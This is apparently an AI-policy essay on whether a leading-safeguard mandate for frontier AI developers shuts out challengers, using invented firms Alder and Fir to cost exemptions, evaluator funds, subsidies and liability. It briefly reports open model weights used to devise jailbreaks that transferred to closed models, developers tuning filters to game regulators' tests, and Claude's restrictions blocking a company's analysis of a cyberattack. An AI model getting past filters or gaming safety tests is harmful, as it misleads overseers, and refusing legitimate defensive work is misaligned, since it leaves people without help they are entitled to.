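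If one failure is enough to cause a disaster, as when a single model helps someone make a pathogen, having more developers increases the danger. Concentration is more dangerous if the disaster is a collapse of services that all rely on AI, because a single flaw could stop them all at once. Vipra and Korinek describe several ways this could happen: companies that adapt a model can inherit its errors, an attacker can tamper with the model's training data, and the model's owner can cut off businesses built on it.

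Real models are not independent, because developers use similar methods, and a leading-practice requirement could make them more alike. If every company copied Alder's filter, an attacker who found a way past it might get past every company's. Letting companies match Alder's results by different means would reduce this danger.

Concentration may also weaken the pressure to be trustworthy, since a monopolist's customers have nowhere else to go. But the research is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews studies of product safety and concludes that reputation gives firms less reason to be careful as competition increases. Some studies of actual products have found that competition harms safety.

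*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that buy access to an AI system and finds that competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. The buyers bear some of the cost of unsafe models, so they will pay more for safe ones. But this competition is among a developer's customers, so it could continue even if the largest labs were shielded from rivals. It also gives the provider little reason to prevent harm to outsiders, who pay no fees. Customer pressure is probably a weak safeguard against catastrophes, whether the AI industry is concentrated or competitive.

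### Displacement to foreign and open-weight models

A rule that burdened only domestic developers might send their users to foreign open-weight models with fewer safeguards. Something like this happened after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The company wanted AI to help it analyse the attack, but Claude's restrictions on cybersecurity work got in the way, according to The American Conservative. It used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

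Refusals like these probably give customers a stronger reason to switch than compliance costs do. In July, Fable 5 already cost about seven times as much as GLM 5.2. If Anthropic had passed on a 23.7% filter cost in full, Fable 5 would have cost about nine times as much, and few customers would have left for that reason. A domestic challenger with prices close to GLM's could lose many more customers if it did the same.

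The protection a domestic safeguard gives depends partly on how soon an open model can do the same things as the safeguarded one. Mozilla and Erickson both estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months, which suggests that an ability now found only in closed models will often reach open ones within months.

They do not show that dangerous abilities follow the same schedule. An open model could take longer to become useful to a weapon-maker if its developer left dangerous biology out of the training data, or less time if someone retrained it to help make weapons. A model that matches last spring's leader on average may also be much better at programming than at laboratory work. A regulator would therefore need to test the dangerous ability directly.

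If the four-month lag did apply, a perfect filter on every American model would delay a patient attacker by about four months. That could be valuable if defenders used the time to repair software or prepare treatments. But such a short delay weakens the case for an expensive misuse filter much more than the case for other safeguards. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face came from inside a leading lab, so controls there would have mattered regardless of what open models could do. Securing model weights would also matter, because a thief could use a stolen model without waiting for an open one to catch up.

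Open models can also weaken the safeguards on closed ones. Vipra and Korinek describe how programmers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to devise attacks that also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. But Gan finds that labs would slow down if they all published their research at once, because none could get ahead. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the same publications.

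Displacement to foreign models also weakens the objection that required safeguards protect domestic incumbents from competition. If customers can easily switch to a foreign model, the rule does not give incumbents that protection. If the law keeps foreign models out, incumbents are better protected, but fewer users escape the safeguards. The more strongly one objection applies to a group of customers, the less the other does. The Hugging Face case shows that displacement happens, but one case is not enough to estimate how many users would leave.

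### The dispute over antitrust relief

The leading labs could agree among themselves on safeguards or a slower pace instead of waiting for a law. In September 2026, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for "certain kinds of safety conversations". *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains the legal risk. Under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, a joint slowdown could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions give only partial protection.

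Eight days after Amodei's essay, Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Federal agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to the newsletter aicentral in *The “Safety” Cartel*.

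Gan's model gives some support to joint action. If only one of three labs slows to the coordinated pace, it achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that all three could achieve together.

Others think the labs can cooperate on safety without an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need one to work together, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's view of the existing options, also sees more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition.

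Some critics reject the companies' request for an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and propose structured safety talks instead. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's "narrow waiver" for conversations. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

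The American Conservative compares the proposal to the old railway cartels. Price-fixing railways wanted every company to publish its rates so that none could secretly undercut the others. Evaluators who checked that every lab was keeping to a slower pace would do a similar job. But an honest safety agreement needs such checks too, because a lab could take the lead by secretly speeding up. The magazine also notes that labs now losing money could save a great deal if they all spent less on training, which gives them a reason to want a slowdown whether or not the danger is real.

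Sharing a test for dangerous biology and jointly limiting research deserve different treatment. Sharing a test limits nobody's output, and the legal opinions lean toward the view that existing law already allows it. A joint limit on research is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection was still an open question in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put it to its contributors. Gan's model has no prices or customer demand, so it cannot show that an exemption would be harmless.

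A leading-practice requirement would avoid much of this dispute, because a company that obeys a statute has not made an agreement with its rivals. The problem would return if the leading labs met privately to decide which safeguard was the strongest, since they could then influence when a competitor could release its model.

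## Can the rule be designed to protect the public without shutting out challengers?

A legislature that wanted every developer to match the strongest safeguards could lighten the burden on challengers by exempting small companies, giving followers more time to comply, accepting any method that protects the public equally well, paying evaluators from a common fund, subsidising newcomers, or relying on liability for harm. Each design weakens at least one of the five conditions for a moat, but most give up some safety. None reduces the other costs of entry, such as the cost of computing power.

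Consider an invented entrant, Fir, whose model is about three months behind the best one. Fir has a budget of $2 billion a year, including $1.3 billion for AI research. It has $200 million in yearly revenue and $3 billion in assets. Copying every safeguard of Alder, the hypothetical leader, would cost Fir 10% of its budget:

| Alder's safeguard | Yearly cost to Fir |
|---|---|
| A filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests | $10 million |
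| A monitoring team that raises this to 96% | $90 million |
| Security of the model's weights | $80 million |
| Outside evaluation | $20 million |
| Total | $200 million |

As in the earlier example, stopping every dangerous request would be worth $200 million a year, because it would lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 500.

### Exemption by size

The American state laws exempt developers with modest revenue from their main duties, so Fir would pay almost nothing to comply. But the public would also get almost no protection against Fir's model, which is nearly as capable as Alder's.

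In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would instead cover companies based on their spending. Their sample clause applies to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research last year or plans to this year. They argue that companies change more slowly than models. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, probably fell below the usual computing threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They also expect a high spending threshold to spare start-ups and ease the pressure toward concentration.

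That threshold would not exempt Fir, which would owe the full $200 million. Provos adds that two comparable models could face different rules just because one came from a company above the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for how to regulate those models.

A threshold based on computing power would be hard to maintain as training costs fall. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, cites a forecast that a model with the abilities implied by the American threshold would cost $1 million to train by 2028, down from more than $150 million in 2024. A regulator would want to raise the threshold to limit its workload, but lower it to keep covering dangerous models. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would fit the purpose better, but Ball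 and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

*Certified Safe* suggests tiers, with reporting duties at the bottom and full certification at the top. This would make the step from no duties to all of them more gradual. The paper also suggests lighter requirements for less risky models, with risk judged partly by the firm's history. Using history this way would favour incumbents, since a new company has none.

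### Time to catch up

A phase-in gives followers a set period to adopt a safeguard after it becomes the standard. By the end of that period, they are more likely to have a cheap way to copy it. Illinois already gives newly covered developers some time before the audit requirement applies to them, and the judges in *Hodgson* accepted delay as a way to avoid concentrating an industry.

The public bears the risk until a safeguard is in place. Giving Fir an extra year to install the filter would save it $10 million but expose the public to $190 million of expected harm. An extra year for the monitoring team would save Fir $90 million and expose the public to only $2 million of expected harm. So legislators should require cheap, effective safeguards at once and allow the most time for expensive ones that prevent little harm.

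The grace period should also start when the safeguard becomes the standard. If it started with each new model, a company that released one every six months could keep claiming a new grace period and never comply. A company founded after the deadline might also need time, but it could be given one grace period that it cannot renew.

### The same protection by other means

Under performance-based regulation, the government specifies a result, lets companies choose how to achieve it, and penalises those that miss it. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) includes this approach among the newer alternatives to detailed rules. An entrant can comply more cheaply if it finds a better method than the leader's. If Fir could match Alder's 96% with $30 million of monitoring software instead of a $90 million team, its total bill would fall to $140 million.

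This works only if the regulator can measure the result. *Certified Safe* describes an American rule for commercial space launches that caps the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast at 0.0001. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for frontier AI. A regulator can at least attack two filters and compare how often they fail, but it cannot count the thieves deterred by better security, so it would probably still have to require specific security measures.

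Companies can also design their products specifically to pass the test. Clark and Hadfield cite carmakers whose software detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran. An AI developer that tuned its filter to the regulator's questions could match Alder's score and still be less safe than Alder.

### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluation costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one when each pays its own evaluator. A common fund could charge developers in proportion to revenue. If the fund needed $200 million a year and the covered developers together earned $150 billion, Fir would contribute about $270,000 instead of paying $20 million.

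Anthropic suggests such a fund mainly to keep evaluators independent. It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning. It proposes that governments explore licences for evaluators and pay to help new ones start. If too few new evaluators start, licensing could leave Fir waiting for one.

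Credit ratings show what can go wrong when the company under review pays. Clark and Hadfield explain that investors originally paid for bond ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers. In 2008, whole classes of mortgage securities fell from the top rating to junk almost overnight. California's SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, lets developers pay market rates to the organisations that assess them but forbids payment that depends on the result, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An evaluator could still be lenient with a client for fear of losing its business.

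Evaluators may depend on a developer for free access to its models as well as for fees. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 of free access to its models to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A common fund could easily pay for that access.

Clark and Hadfield would use competition to bring down the price of regulation. Clark worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper and later co-founded Anthropic. Under their plan, the government would set targets and license several private regulators to meet them. Every developer would have to hire a regulator but could switch to a cheaper one. A regulator could not win business by being lax, because it would lose its licence if it missed the government's targets.

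A similar system exists for medical devices. By August 2018 it had 14 private auditors and 2,711 participating manufacturers. Frontier AI is much smaller, with five to ten developers in the United States by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count. If ten developers hired five regulators, each regulator would have about two clients, and offending one could cost it half its income. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that competition might fail in a market with only two or three developers.

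The government would also need enough staff to check the private regulators. The US aviation regulator let manufacturers such as Boeing do much of their own certification work. One of its inspectors was responsible for nearly 400 people doing this work but reviewed only nine of them in 2014.

### Subsidies from fees

*Certified Safe* proposes requiring companies to get government permission before training a very large model and again before releasing it, much as aircraft makers need approval for a new design. The paper accepts that this could favour large firms, because frequent applicants tend to get approval faster and with less evidence. It calls this a "shallow challenge" and suggests using fees on the industry to subsidise small firms and new entrants, which would also get more help from the agency.

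Fees on companies are a precedent for raising the money. In 2024, they supplied $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion that the US Food and Drug Administration budgeted for the safety of medical products. But they mostly support the agency's own work, such as faster reviews, so they are not evidence that subsidies for entrants succeed.

If fees paid half of Fir's security costs, its bill would fall from $200 million to $160 million with no loss of protection. The fees would take less than 0.03% of the industry's $150 billion revenue. Subsidies would also make it less profitable for a leader to raise its rivals' costs. Suppose Alder adopts a $100 million measure that five followers must copy at the same price. If the fees cover half of the followers' $500 million and Alder pays 40% of those fees, Alder's cost doubles to $200 million. The drawback is that Alder would pay the same extra $100 million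 for a measure that did make people safer.

The description "shallow" seems too optimistic. A subsidy cannot shorten a fixed waiting period or quickly produce more experienced security staff. An agency that relies on the largest developers for its budget may hesitate to offend them, and *Certified Safe* itself warns about regulatory capture. Legislators would also have to persuade voters that a company spending $2 billion a year needs help.

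### Liability for harm

Erickson objected to audits because they are a fixed cost, while liability grows with the harm a product does. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, develops this argument by comparing AI with fraud. It argues that the law should prosecute people who commit fraud, not make everyone who builds a tool assess how a fraudster might use it. Audits and assessments take a start-up's money and staff time even if its product never hurts anyone. A blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that liability "scales automatically" and doesn't require people to agree beforehand on how much risk is acceptable.

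Replacing audits with liability would save Fir very little, because the $800,000 estimated earlier for an Illinois audit is 0.04% of Fir's budget. Fir would save much more if liability also replaced the duty to adopt safeguards, but then it would have too little reason to be careful.

The legal economist Steven Shavell explained why. A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause will ignore any liability beyond its assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies his argument to AI legal services, where many providers are young companies with little money. Fir has $3 billion, so it would bear only 3% of a $100 billion disaster. The filter prevents $190 million of expected harm a year, but it saves Fir only

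$190 million × 3/100 = $5.7 million

in expected damages, less than the $10 million it costs. Alder would save the full $190 million if it had $100 billion to lose. Liability alone would therefore give Alder good reason to buy the filter and Fir a reason to do without it. That would help Fir compete, but attackers could simply choose Fir's model.

Lawsuits have other weaknesses. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, negligence is the only route to liability clearly available under current law, and courts apply it narrowly. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether it was reasonable to drive such a large car. A court might likewise ask whether Fir's filter was working, but not whether Fir should have released the model at all. Strict liability would avoid this problem by making a developer pay even if it took reasonable precautions. But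 a court would still have to divide the blame among the developer, the cloud provider, the business that adapted the model and the user, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that open models make this harder.

Compulsory insurance could partly make up for a small developer's lack of money. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, borrows the idea from nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused or could easily have caused a catastrophe, and would have to insure against them. If Fir needed $10 billion of cover, the filter would reduce the insurer's expected payments by $19 million a year. An insurer that priced the risk accurately could offer Fir a discount larger than the filter's cost.

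Insurance would give developers less reason to adopt expensive safeguards. Suppose Alder's $80 million security programme prevents $160 million of expected harm from a similar disaster. Fir would need $50 billion of cover before the saving on its premiums matched the cost of the programme. An insurer could insist on the programme anyway, but it would then be setting standards and checking compliance much as a regulator does. Trout says that insurance is "not a substitute for regulation".

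Courts could also punish near misses. A LawAI commentary argues that a judgment would be unenforceable after an uninsurable catastrophe, so developers should pay when a smaller accident suggests a much larger one could easily have happened. If near misses were ten times as common as disasters and each cost Fir $1 billion, the filter would save Fir $19 million a year. Courts would have to judge how close each accident came to catastrophe, which the two sides would dispute.

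A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier companies share any liability that the company responsible for the harm could not pay. Alder would then have a reason to watch Fir's safeguards, but also a stronger reason to want Fir out of the market.

Liability and audits can also work together. Under SB 813 as enacted, Fir or Alder could cite a good audit that follows a recognised standard in its defence if sued over harm, but the audit would not decide the case. An earlier version would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have favoured companies able to pay for certification.

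### Who decides what counts as leading practice

All these designs still give Alder too much power if any measure it adopts automatically becomes the standard. To prevent that, a public body independent of the labs could decide which safeguards to require. Any developer or researcher could propose one. The body would measure how much each proposal added to existing protection and require it only if the cost was not grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

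Alder's monitoring team would fail the cost test because it costs 45 times what its extra protection is worth. Fir's $30 million software costs 15 times its benefit, so it would also fail if the limit were ten times. If someone later offered the same improvement for $15 million, it would pass under that limit, and both companies would have to adopt it or something equally good.

The body should judge a measure by what it would cost a typical follower. Suppose the earlier rule against sharing a data centre with other tenants would cost Alder, which owns its buildings, $5 million and Fir, which rents, $150 million. If the rule prevented $12 million of expected harm at either company, it would easily pass at Alder's cost but fail at Fir's. A rich follower that rented its data centres would face the same cost as Fir, so using Fir's figure does not excuse Fir for being poor.

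The same body could reduce the ratchet effect by letting a leading developer try a safeguard for a year without making it mandatory for anyone, and by dropping requirements that turned out to be useless.

California has moved part of the way toward such a body. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write both minimum standards and "advanced" ones that reflected emerging best practices, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law has no commission, but requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for verification organisations by January 1, 2028, with advice from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

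Engineers from rival companies would probably object if Alder proposed a measure that only Alder could afford. They might not object to one that all the established companies could afford but Fir could not. The law lists start-ups among the groups the agency should consult "as appropriate", which does not guarantee them a place in the working groups. The law is voluntary, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, so the stakes are low for now. If a later law made the standards compulsory, entrants would need a guaranteed place.

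The body would also need its own computers and testers. *Certified Safe* suggests that a short-staffed regulator could get automated tests from "more trusted developers". If Alder wrote the test, it could choose questions that its own filter handled well and regain much of the influence that an independent body was meant to remove.

### What Fir would pay

Several of the designs can be combined. The table applies them to Fir in turn, and each row includes the changes above it.

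| Rule | Fir's yearly bill | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Copy everything Alder does | $200 million | 10% |
| Drop the monitoring team, which fails the cost test | $110 million | 5.5% |
| Pay evaluators from a common fund | About $90 million | 4.5% |
| Pay half of Fir's security costs from fees | About $50 million | 2.5% |

The public would give up only the monitoring team's $2 million of expected protection a year. Other developers would pay about $60 million more through the fund, or 0.04% of their revenue. Liability would remain, giving Alder, which has more to lose, a reason to do more than the rule required.

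Giving Fir an extra year to build the security programme would save it another $40 million but expose the public to $160 million of expected harm. The delay would be worthwhile only if Fir would otherwise leave the market and its customers would lose more than the $120 million difference. It might be better to let Fir rent secure computing while it prepares its own.

In this example, the cost test saves Fir $90 million a year, while the common fund and the subsidy together save it about $60 million. Fir would lose that $90 million saving if the body relied on Alder's own account of how well its monitoring team worked. These costs are invented, and a different mix would change the result. If security cost Fir $500 million instead of $80 million, the subsidy would matter most.
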